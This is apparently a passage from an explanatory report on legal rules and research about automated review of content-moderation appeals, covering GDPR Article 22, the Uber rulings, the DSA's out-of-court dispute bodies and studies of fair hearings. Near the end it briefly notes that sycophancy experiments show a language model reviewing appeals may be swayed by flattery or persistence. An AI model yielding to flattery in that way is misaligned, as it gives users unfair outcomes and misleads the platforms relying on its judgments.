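A user whose appeal failed within minutes could ask whether software had decided it and what information it had used. Companies normally have a month to answer and can take two more in complex cases, which is a long time for someone who earns a living from the account. A platform could still avoid giving details by saying that a person was involved or that the decision was not serious enough to require them. The user would then have to take the dispute to a data protection authority or a court, which could ask for the internal records.

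### The attempt to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would have let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. That would have removed the objection that platforms have enough staff to handle appeals. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

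A draft compromise between EU governments then dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In mid-July 2026 the wider GDPR amendments were still before the Council and the European Parliament, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). No amendment appeared to have passed by early December, so the original Article 22 still applied. Governments and the Parliament could still restore the change before agreeing on a final text.

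### Uber and Ola

The best-known rulings on token human review come from disputes between drivers and ride-hailing companies. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company said that a risk team in Kraków investigated such cases and that two team members had to agree before it deactivated an account. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted that these were human decisions.

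The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on April 4, 2023. It found that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. The court wanted evidence that the Kraków team had made a difference, not just that it had a procedure and the power on paper to stop a deactivation. A platform that says people make the final decision on account appeals could face the same demand. Records of how often reviewers overruled the software and what they looked at would help it respond.

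In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court applied Article 22 to the scores that Ola's software gave drivers, including one for the probability of fraud. The rulings mainly gave drivers a right to information about these systems, which can help them challenge a dismissal but doesn't restore their accounts or lost income.

On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case followed complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the system. Uber has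 stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). If none of Article 22's exceptions applies, a company can't let software deactivate someone and offer a human appeal afterwards. The Digital Services Act allows software to decide first and a human to review the decision later.

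### The Platform Work Directive

Drivers and couriers in the EU are getting more specific protection under the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, even if the worker is self-employed. The staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the company may not punish them for doing so. No other law discussed here protects reviewers in this way, although a moderator who fears missing a quota has a reason to uphold the automated decision.

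Workers can also ask a contact person for an explanation and then request a review. The company must reply in writing within two weeks. The article is headed "Human review", but its rules on the review itself refer only to the company, without specifying a human reviewer. A company could try to argue that review by software is enough for the less serious decisions that software may make alone, but the heading makes that a weak argument, and national laws may rule it out.

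EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law and the GDPR.

The directive probably doesn't cover most people who earn money from posts. Couriers deliver meals that customers order through the platform, while YouTube creators usually decide what to make and then earn a share of the advertising revenue. Nani Josh, the animator whose YouTube appeal reportedly failed in five minutes, might lose as much income as a deactivated driver but probably wouldn't get the same protection.

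### The UK's looser rule

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban in Article 22 of the UK GDPR from February 5, 2026. Companies can now let software make most significant decisions alone, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and make human intervention available.

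The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means. For now, the Act doesn't specify a reviewer's powers as precisely as the EU guidelines do. Still, a review would hardly count as meaningful if the reviewer couldn't change the result.

UK companies can have software review an appeal before a person does. A platform could automatically remove an account, let software reject the first appeal, and offer human review only to users who ask again. Companies in the EU could try this too when they rely on a contract or consent, but they would first have to show that an exception to the ban applied.

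### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decisions apply when a business uses technology to replace human judgement in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. The business must normally let people opt out, but it doesn't have to if they can appeal to a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the software's output and has the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the information the person submits.

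The state's privacy regulator finalised the rules in July 2025, and businesses must comply with this part from January 1, 2027. A machine re-review would not qualify a business for the human-appeal exemption. But a lender that offers the opt-out doesn't need the exemption, so under these rules it could let software answer every complaint from people who didn't opt out. The opt-out is a poor substitute for an appeal, because people have to decide whether they trust the software before they know it has made a mistake. Some uses in hiring and assigning work are also exempt from the opt-out if the tool works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

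Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, covering important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. It gave people a right to appeal an unfavourable decision and required human review "if technically feasible". Human review is nearly always technically feasible, even when it is expensive. Lawmakers postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before it took effect, with a narrower law that applies from January 1, 2027. The new law requires meaningful human review only as far as this is commercially reasonable, which makes it easier for companies to argue that review is too expensive.

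Both states' rules are aimed at decisions such as refusing someone a loan or a job, not at ordinary account bans, even when a ban means that a Californian loses 20 years of family photos on Facebook. A platform's contractor would have a better claim, but most creators would have to argue that their payments are compensation for work.

### How the rules compare

| Law | What triggers review | Must a person decide? | Authority the person needs | Main exceptions or limits |
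|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; then on request | To change the decision | Contract, consent or an authorising law |
| Platform Work Directive | A decision about a platform worker that software makes or supports | Yes, from the start, for suspensions and terminations | To override the software | Depends on national law |
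| UK Act of 2025 | A solely automated decision with serious effects | On request | Not spelled out, but involvement must be meaningful | Stricter limits for sensitive data |
| California, from 2027 | A significant automated decision in a listed field | Only if the business chooses a human appeal over an opt-out | To change the decision | Some hiring and work allocation |
| Colorado, from 2027 | An unfavourable decision in a listed field | Where commercially reasonable | Enough for a meaningful review | Cost can limit the duty |

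An automated review of an appeal could be final in California if the business offers an opt-out, and in Colorado if human review would be commercially unreasonable. It would also be enough under Article 22 and the UK Act for decisions that aren't serious, because neither gives a right to human review of them. Platforms in the EU would still have to comply with the Digital Services Act, which makes no exception for minor decisions such as hiding a comment.

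The right to ask for human review also helps fewer people than it seems to when software decides the appeal first. In the earlier example of 1,000 appeals, software with errors similar to those of the original system wrongly rejected 186 people. If a fifth of them asked for human review, a flawless reviewer could help about 37, and the other 149 would lose without anyone having read their case. More of them would probably ask if the rejection notice stated plainly that software had made the decision and included a button to request human review.

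## Review outside the platform

A user in the EU whose appeal fails can take the dispute to an independent body or to court, whether a person or software rejected the appeal. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, national regulators certify the independent bodies to review platforms' decisions. Users can choose any certified body that covers their platform, language and type of dispute. There were eleven of these out-of-court dispute settlement bodies by September 2026, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026).

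One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and a few other services. Its seed money came from the trust that funds the Oversight Board, which Meta set up. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was satisfied that the centre is independent of Meta, according to the regulator's *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025).

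### How an Article 21 case works

Users don't have to appeal to the platform first, as the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* explains. The Appeals Centre still encourages them to do so, because the platform may correct the mistake itself.

Appeals Centre Europe first checks whether it can take the case. Its *Rules of Procedure* require the user to be in the EU and at least 16. Someone who has lost a post or an account has six months to file. The centre judges only whether the platform followed its own rules, so disputes about illegal content have to go elsewhere. One option is Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September and also covers accounts suspended over illegal content.

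In the year to March 2026, the Appeals Centre also turned away disputes about hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material. Both exclusions would have applied to a user like Athenia Rodney, whose hacked accounts Meta deleted over alleged child exploitation material. The centre seems to have since relaxed its exclusion of disputes about child sexual abuse material. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* reports that 29% of eligible disputes from Ireland in the latest figures concerned child exploitation and abuse.

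Filing is free. The Act allows bodies to charge users a nominal fee, but the Appeals Centre never collected the €5 it had announced, and Hungary's body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. The platform pays the body whoever wins. Sullivan and colleagues say competition for users drove fees to zero, and argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They point out that the laboratory experiment behind Article 21 tested a different system, in which the outside body's rulings were binding and complainants who lost their case also lost their fee. Platforms in that experiment made more accurate decisions when users could turn to the outside body.

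That is a good reason not to cite the experiment as evidence that the present system works. Sullivan and colleagues write from experience with a working group of platforms, which pay the fees. Users win too often for most of the reviewed disputes to be frivolous, but free filing does bring in many cases that the bodies can't take. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, declared 4,281 of 8,749 cases inadmissible, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights.

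The user then makes their case in up to 3,500 characters, and the centre asks the platform for the disputed content and the grounds for its decision. The platform must engage in good faith. For a suspended account, the centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. This works if one post led to the suspension, but if the account had built up strikes, the centre doesn't review the earlier posts.

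A professional case reviewer decides whether the platform applied its rules correctly, and can pass difficult cases to a specialist who also considers human rights. The reviewer can uphold a removal under a rule the platform did not cite, so a user may lose because of a rule they never had a chance to address. Decisions took an average of 65 days in the year to March 2026, and the centre says it has since cut the average by two weeks.

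The platform can reject the ruling. Lawmakers made these rulings non-binding because of fears that private bodies would take over the work of the courts.

The reviewer decides whether the post broke the platform's rules and does not examine how the platform handled the appeal. Someone whose appeal failed because the platform reused a score could win without the centre considering whether software alone had rejected the appeal, so these rulings won't settle what Article 20(6) requires.

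### What the Appeals Centre decided

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* counts more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. By the end of March the centre had made about 10,300 decisions. It reviewed the content in 2,907 of these and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those reviewed. The other 7,378 were default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't supply what the centre needs.

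| What the user disputed | Reviewed on the merits | Overturned on the merits | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| The removal of their post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| A post the platform left up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |

The 59% figure mostly reflects disputes about other people's posts. The centre made only about 720 rulings on the merits for people who had lost a post or an account themselves, and those users won 49% of them.

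The results also vary by policy area. The table shows the areas with the most reviewed cases.

| Policy area | Removals reviewed | Overturned | Left-up posts reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 77 | 45% | 1,433 | 70% |
| Misinformation | 12 | 0% | 310 | 31% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 229 | 48% | 18 | 61% |
| Violence and crime | 20 | 60% | 183 | 75% |
| Restricted goods and services | 100 | 65% | 19 | 0% |
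| Harassment and bullying | 40 | 43% | 79 | 37% |
| Fraud and scams | 33 | 58% | 45 | 80% |

On restricted goods, the centre overturned most of the removals and none of the decisions to leave a post up, so in these cases the platforms tended to remove too much. On violence and crime or scams, they wrongly removed some posts and wrongly left others up.

### Default decisions

A default decision means the platform didn't provide enough information. It is not a finding on whether the user broke the rules. User Rights has the same problem. Of the cases about restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favour.

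Default decisions are most common for suspended accounts because the platform holds the evidence. Once the platform has had 30 days to respond, the Appeals Centre can open the link to a post that is still online, but it can't view a deleted post or a closed account. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Google sent two of the more than 850 items the centre requested between October 2025 and September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

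Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the post, or send only the text of the user's profile. Thomas Hughes, who runs the Appeals Centre, said they often blame "operational limitations", according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*. Eder and colleagues note that some platforms have trouble tracking a moderation decision from start to finish. These limitations may be real, but if a platform can't find the post that led to a ban, it is hard to see how anyone there could have reviewed it when the user appealed, unless the platform has deleted it since.

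For the user, a default decision is a win that usually changes nothing. The centre says it hears from frustrated users every week.

Making default decisions binding would give platforms a strong reason to find the evidence, but it would also restore many accounts that should have stayed closed. The centre sided with the platform in 65% of the account cases it could review. If the other 5,000 or so were similar, binding default decisions would have restored more than 3,000 accounts whose owners had broken the rules. A better rule might give the platform a second deadline and require it to restore the account only if it still hasn't produced the evidence by then.

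### Why the success rates differ

Published success rates for out-of-court disputes range from about half to nearly nine in ten.

| Source and period | What it counts | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, first half of 2025 | Closed cases on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 52% |
| Maynard, second half of 2025 | All decided disputes with very large platforms | 85.5% |
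| User Rights, 2025 | All concluded cases | 84.4% |
| User Rights, 2025 | Cases with a substantive legal review | 72.1% |
| Appeals Centre, April 2025 to March 2026 | All decisions | 88% |
| Appeals Centre, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions on the merits | 59% |
| Appeals Centre, October 2025 to September 2026 | Decisions on the merits | 74% |

The Appeals Centre reported that users won 59% of cases in the year to March 2026 excluding default decisions, and 88% including them. Default decisions probably also explain most of the gap between the European Commission's 52% and Maynard's 85.5%. The Appeals Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts, which produce most of its default decisions, in June 2025, just as the period covered by the Commission's figure was ending. If users won 59% of the cases decided on the merits and all the default decisions, an overall rate of 85.5%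 would mean that about 65% of decisions were defaults.

Some platforms also reverse their decision before the body rules, which counts as a success for the user. This happened in 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed.

The rise from 59% to 74% at the Appeals Centre has a different cause, since both figures exclude default decisions. The growing number of scam disputes probably explains part of it. By March 2026, the centre had reviewed only 45 scam posts that platforms had left up. By September, it had reviewed more than 1,000 and found that 86% broke the platform's rules.

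### Why disputed cases are not a random sample

Maynard reports that users took 14,989 disputes with very large platforms to outside bodies in the second half of 2025. That is about one for every 3,000 of the 45.3 million internal complaints with disclosed outcomes.

The outcomes of these disputes are weak evidence of how often platforms wrongly reject appeals. People have to know that the bodies exist, and the Appeals Centre complains that platforms do too little to tell them. They also have to care enough to file again after losing, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. If platforms wrongly rejected only 5% of appeals, but wronged users were about 18 times as likely as others to get a decision on the merits, users would still win 49% of those decisions.

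Organisations also submit cases in bulk. Three groups that campaign against hate speech or promote online safety and media diversity brought more than 1,000 of the cases the Appeals Centre reviewed over posts that platforms had left up, roughly half of all such cases. The centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 68% of the three groups' cases, and in 84% of those from one of them, the Slovak association digiQ. Groups like these can recognise a clear violation and have no reason to submit weak cases. Another organisation, Vigilia Tech, sent hundreds of disputes about racist comments on a single football match and won all 20 that the centre reviewed before its report.

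Platforms also affect the sample by choosing which evidence to send. A company might send only the posts that are easy to find, or those where it is most confident in its decision, which would lower users' success rate in cases decided on the merits. When a platform concedes its obvious mistakes early, the harder cases remain for a ruling.

None of the published success rates separates appeals that software rejected from those that people rejected. The Appeals Centre already asks platforms to confirm the outcome of any internal appeal. If it also recorded whether software or a person had decided that appeal, it could compare success rates for the two groups, although it would have to allow for differences in the kinds of cases.

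### Do dispute bodies use automation?

The Appeals Centre says that full-time professional reviewers decide its cases, but it uses software for translation. Users fill in its forms in one of seven languages, but the disputed post can be in most languages spoken in the EU. The regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, certified the centre partly because of its tools for translating text and audio and for reading text in images. The regulator expects the centre to check the quality of the translations periodically, and to hire human translators when the software isn't good enough.

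How a post is translated can decide the outcome of a case. Hughes says that people evade moderation filters by replacing slurs with symbols or mixing alphabets, and a translation tool could easily miss the same tricks. Most of digiQ's disputes concerned posts in Slovak, which is not one of the seven languages. The centre could reduce this risk by publishing how often its reviewers rely on machine translation and how often it overturns decisions in those cases.

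Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission tells users in *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act* that the dispute bodies "guarantee human review". The Act contains no such guarantee. Article 20(6) restricts automation only in platforms' own complaint systems. The conditions for certification, listed in the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, cover independence, expertise, pay, accessibility, efficiency and fair rules. The requirement that pay not depend on the outcome seems to imply that people make the decisions, but the conditions don't prohibit a body from using a language model to draft rulings.

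The EU's AI Act may not fill this gap. It classes AI as high-risk when it is used to help a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. But the Act's preamble refers to dispute resolution whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. A body under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act could argue that its rulings have no legal effects because they aren't binding, and that it applies a platform's rules, not the law. Translation tools are even less likely to count as high-risk, because the AI Act makes exceptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks.

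Pressure to automate will grow with the caseload. The Appeals Centre received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and has more than doubled its review team. Platforms left their decisions unchanged in about 27.6 million complaints in the second half of 2025. If users had taken 1% of those to outside bodies, the bodies would have received 276,000 disputes, about 18 times the actual number. The Appeals Centre can temporarily cap the number it accepts, but the users it turns away would need another body with capacity. Outside bodies could start using language models for the same reasons platforms do. If those models resembled the platforms' own, they would repeat many of the same mistakes.

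### Going to court

Users can sue a platform at any time, with or without a ruling from a dispute body, but the Appeals Centre won't take a dispute that a court is considering or has already resolved. A court can order a platform to restore an account and can decide whether the law allowed software alone to reject the appeal.

Few people will sue over a deleted post, since a lawyer would cost far more than most posts are worth. A lawsuit makes more sense for someone who has lost a business account. Eder and colleagues suggest that a well-reasoned ruling can help users decide whether to go to court by showing them how strong their case is. Most people with suspended accounts receive a default decision, which can't show them this. Under its 2025 rules, the Appeals Centre promised an explanation only for certain cases that reviewers had escalated, but it now plans to give more detail about its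 reasons.

### Can outside review discipline automated appeals?

The effect of a ruling depends heavily on the platform. User Rights measures how often its cases end as it recommended, including cases that the platform won or conceded. The share was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% of cases against Meta.

The Appeals Centre made more than 1,000 rulings in the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Individual users sometimes succeed. A Czech photographer who complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude got the picture back on Facebook in March 2026.

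The fees are also too small to make platforms change how they handle appeals. If each dispute cost a platform €100, the 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025 would have cost all the very large platforms together about €1.5 million. Having a person spend two minutes reading each of the 27.6 million unsuccessful complaints, at €20 an hour, would have cost about €18 million. Human review would save platforms money only if there were more than 12 times as many disputes and it prevented all of them.

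Outside rulings can still expose errors the platform's own system keeps missing, such as Slovak hate speech that gets past its filters. The Act lists carrying out these rulings as one way very large platforms can reduce the wider risks they create. The Appeals Centre has also sent examples from its cases to the European Commission and national regulators for their report on those risks.

Random sampling would make outside review much more informative. The Appeals Centre's 2,907 rulings on the merits aren't a random sample, although they outnumber the 1,825 cases in the earlier audit example. If each large platform had to send a dispute body a random sample of its rejected appeals with all the evidence, the body could measure how often the internal system fails, including for people who give up after the first rejection.

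The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, concludes that out-of-court settlement is working and developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures and good-faith cooperation. It identifies problems with eligibility, information exchange, notices to users, fees and the implementation of rulings. On December 4, the Commission invited public comments for its evaluation of the DSA, which will cover internal complaints and out-of-court settlement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

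## Whether a machine can give a fair hearing

Someone who loses an appeal may think that the decision was wrong, that nobody listened, or both. A more accurate machine would address the first complaint but perhaps not the second. Surveys and experiments give some idea of what users want from an appeal, but legal scholars disagree about how much of that platforms owe them.

### What users report

*Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (West, 2018) surveyed 519 social media users who had experienced moderation. Lyons and colleagues report that 230 of them had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. People who appealed complained that they got no instructions or no reply, and that they couldn't reach a person. Some of those who didn't appeal hadn't known how, or had expected no response.

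Nearly half of West's respondents had appealed, whereas Facebook receives about one complaint for every ten posts it removes in the EU. The figures measure different things, and her sample probably leans towards people who felt strongly about what had happened to them. Even so, her survey gives platforms a reason not to treat a low appeal rate as a sign that users are satisfied.

Most people whose post is removed think it should have stayed up. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal, and only 18% accepted that it was appropriate. Many of the others must have been wrong about their posts, so a feeling of unfairness is poor evidence that a particular decision was wrong. Helpful feedback made removals seem fairer to users.

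*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several ways of appealing an automated decision with having no appeal at all. None of the appeal designs improved participants' ratings of how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decisions seemed, or of how much control they felt.

Participants' written appeals suggest a possible reason. People disputed the decision but also objected to the aims of moderation, to automation itself and to inconsistent enforcement. An appeal process that can only uphold or reverse the decision cannot address those objections.

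The experiment measured users' perceptions, which can differ from results. An appeals process that corrects a third of a platform's mistakes is worth having even if it doesn't increase users' trust in the platform, though users might give higher ratings to a friendly chatbot that corrects none.

General surveys also provide little information about the people with the most to lose. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are) studied users in fields such as activism, sex work and sex education who had lost content or accounts. It found worrying loopholes in both platforms' automated appeals.

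### Whom people trust to decide

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, asked 93 US Facebook users to judge four moderation decisions each. The researchers picked nine real posts that divided opinion and decided at random whether each stayed up. They told participants that a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users had made the decision. Participants then answered five questions about it, including whether they trusted it, whether it was fair and whether the decision-maker should have the authority, for a total score with a 20-point range.

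Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Whether participants agreed with the outcome made a difference of up to 7.4 points, about four times as much. When participants compared the four directly at the end, some named more than one.

| Decision-maker | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
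| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

For appeals, the comparison between contractors and algorithms matters most, because large platforms mainly rely on those two. Contractors scored 0.8 points higher, which could easily be chance, though the study was too small to rule out a real advantage of about two points. A user who asks for human review may expect something like the expert panel but will probably get a contractor. Participants worried that a single contractor would follow personal biases or the company's agenda, and 42% said in some form that groups were more trustworthy or impartial than individuals.

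These participants were bystanders who had lost nothing. People affected by an algorithm's decision tend to want a human to review it. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues at the University of Melbourne had people choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer.

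*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, a follow-up by Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), suggests that one reason people prefer human review is that they think a human is easier to influence. Consistent with this, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the result and made sure the reviewer understood them.

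Wanting to be understood is a good reason for a hearing. It is a stronger reason than wanting a reviewer who is easier to sway, because guilty users want that just as much as innocent ones do.

A person working with software may be enough to give a fair hearing. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, interviewed 21 people who rent out holiday homes, then gave 223 participants a scenario in which a city looks for illegal rentals. Participants saw a human working with an AI system as more capable and better intentioned than the AI alone. Earlier experiments had mixed results. In one, by some of the same researchers, having a person step in only when the AI's confidence was low made no significant difference to how fair people thought the process was. A platform that sends reviewers only the cases near its threshold may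 therefore do little to make its process seem fairer.

People do not always prefer a human decision-maker. In a survey described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, respondents chose an algorithm 52.2% of the time. *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023) reports a preliminary finding that people were about evenly split, but moved strongly towards the algorithm after reading a short account of the data it used. In an experiment reported in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), 66% preferred an algorithm's recommendations to those of an equally accurate person. Adding a human made people more willing to use the algorithm but made the decisions less accurate.

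All these people were choosing a decision-maker before any decision had been made. Software has often already decided against a user who appeals, and that user can reasonably want the next opinion to come from a different source.

Most of this research predates language models that can discuss a case with the user. A quarter of the participants in the study by Pan and colleagues said in some form that algorithms miss nuance and context. They might say this less often about a current model that quotes the caption and answers the user's argument. The effect of disagreeing with the outcome should change less, because it has little to do with the technology, and so should the frustration of getting no reply.

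### Is accuracy enough?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that people have no general right to have a human decide their case. He considers several grounds for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in participating and receiving reasons, and concludes that none justifies it in general. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

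Simple arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose 300 people in a batch of appeals deserve to win. If human reviewers wrongly reject 15% of them and a machine wrongly rejects 10%, human reviewers would wrong 45 people and the machine 30. Insisting on human review would therefore wrong 15 more people, who could reasonably question how it had benefited them.

A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 95% of the posts it scores at 0.95 break the rule. Among 100 such posts, about five break no rule, but they have the same score as the rest. Telling them apart requires information that the score didn't take into account, and an appeal gives the user a chance to supply it.

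Suppose some users can show that they work for a news outlet and were reporting on an event. If 80% of the innocent users and only 4% of those who broke the rule can show this, then about four people in each group will, out of every 100 users. The probability that their posts broke the rule falls from 95% to about 49%. A platform that still rejects their appeals based on the original score of 0.95 is no longer making a well-calibrated decision, so Huq's standard is a good argument against reusing the score.

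A model calibrated on all removals would also be far too confident that the appealed ones were correct. In an earlier example, mistakes made up 1% of removals but 9% of appeals.

High overall accuracy can hide serious failures too. In a 2026 post on automated moderation, EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group) cites internal Meta documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to the documents, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. If Arabic is a small part of what a system handles, its overall accuracy could still be high. Huq sees discrimination as one of the problems his right should address, so he wouldn't accept high overall accuracy as sufficient.

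Accuracy is harder to define when people disagree about the right answer, as they did about the nine posts in the Facebook experiment. A model can apply the company's reading of a rule perfectly even when the user is objecting to that reading. But in disputes over plain facts, such as whether an invoice is genuine, an accurate machine may be all the user needs.

### Does the listener have to be a person?

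*The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, defends an individual right to contest automated decisions. Kaminski and Urban base this right on due process, the legal principle that the state should follow a fair procedure before it takes something important from someone. They also discuss whether a law should set precise rules for the procedure or a general standard, and whether it should guarantee only a procedure or also a right to a certain result.

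The details of an appeal process matter because the company usually runs it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) quotes Kaminski, who has questioned whether a company whose interests differ from its users' can provide "adequate process and fair results". The paper analyses 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics principles. The submitters disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that it exists to protect individuals, and they treated it as requiring the same processes as challenges to human decisions. Notice, reasons and a chance to respond are fairly easy to apply to machine decisions, but a further argument is needed to show that a person must be the judge.

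The Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards drawn up by civil society groups, call for appeals to go to a person or panel who had no part in the initial decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly and users to be able to add context. In EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), Jillian York and Corynne McSherry accept that automation has become a permanent part of moderation, so EFF's demand is mostly about which parts of the process people should still handle.

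EFF's main reasons are that software handles context poorly and that its mistakes disproportionately affect groups such as journalists, activists and artists. Both reasons concern accuracy, so better models would weaken them.

Other reasons for preferring a human reviewer would still apply if models improved. The qualitative study *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) found that people in four countries saw AI as less flexible and compassionate than a human. Compassion matters a lot when a user admits the offence and asks for another chance. But a human contractor who has a quota and must apply the rules literally can't offer much of it either.

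Being heard means, at a minimum, that what you say could change the result. A reviewer who agrees with the software after three seconds doesn't meet that condition. A language model can meet it if it changes its decisions in response to good arguments but not bad ones. Whether the model understands the argument in some deeper sense doesn't affect whether the post is restored. But it matters that reasons influence the model more than persistence or flattery do, and the experiments on sycophancy show that platforms can't assume this.

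Responsibility is harder to hand over to software. A manager can ask an employee to justify a decision, and the employee can tell the manager that a rule is producing absurd results. A platform could have its software flag such cases, but someone with the authority to change the rule has to read the flags.

Users can be heard without a person deciding every appeal, but the case for human review grows with the stakes. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* says that, ideally, a person would have to review any permanent ban of an established account run by a human before it took effect, and the user would also have a time-limited appeal. Limiting this to established accounts leaves out most spam operations, which could otherwise take up much of the reviewers' time. That seems better than EFF's approach, which would require a person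 to decide the appeal of every removed comment.

### Can repairing the system make up for a wrong decision?

Douek objects to reviewing posts one by one while the design of the system stays the same, and that objection applies to human appeals as much as to automated ones.

Facebook's former policy on real names is a good example of what she means. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recounts how Facebook's automated systems suspended Native American users with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Many of these users appealed, but the systems didn't change, and Facebook changed the process only after the community turned to the press. One of the users, Lance Brown Eyes, told *The Washington Post* that he had got his name back, but asked about all the others.

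His own appeal still mattered because it got him his name back, which a better system for future users wouldn't have done by itself.

Suppose a faulty classifier wrongly removes 1,000 posts a day for 30 days before engineers fix it. The repair protects everyone who posts afterwards, but the 30,000 posts are still down. If owners appeal a tenth of the removals and win every time, 27,000 posts stay down, so Douek is right that appeals alone leave most of the damage in place. The platform would have to run the repaired classifier over its old removals to find the rest.

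A successful appeal can't undo every loss. Vaccaro and colleagues describe how Francie Latour posted on Facebook after a man shouted racist abuse at her two young sons in a grocery store. She repeated his words, and Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes, when only two friends had responded. Restoring it a month later would have done little for someone who wanted support that day. Software could have helped her by deciding an appeal in minutes, but only if it could tell abuse from a report of abuse.

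Users can also help repair the system. Vaccaro and colleagues held nine workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation had harmed (people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists). The participants mostly proposed better representation of such groups, better communication and more compassion. Representation comes closest to answering Douek, since it gives people a say in the rules and tools before anyone loses a post. The workshops are useful evidence of what people want, but weaker evidence of what works, because the groups were small and their ideas were untested.

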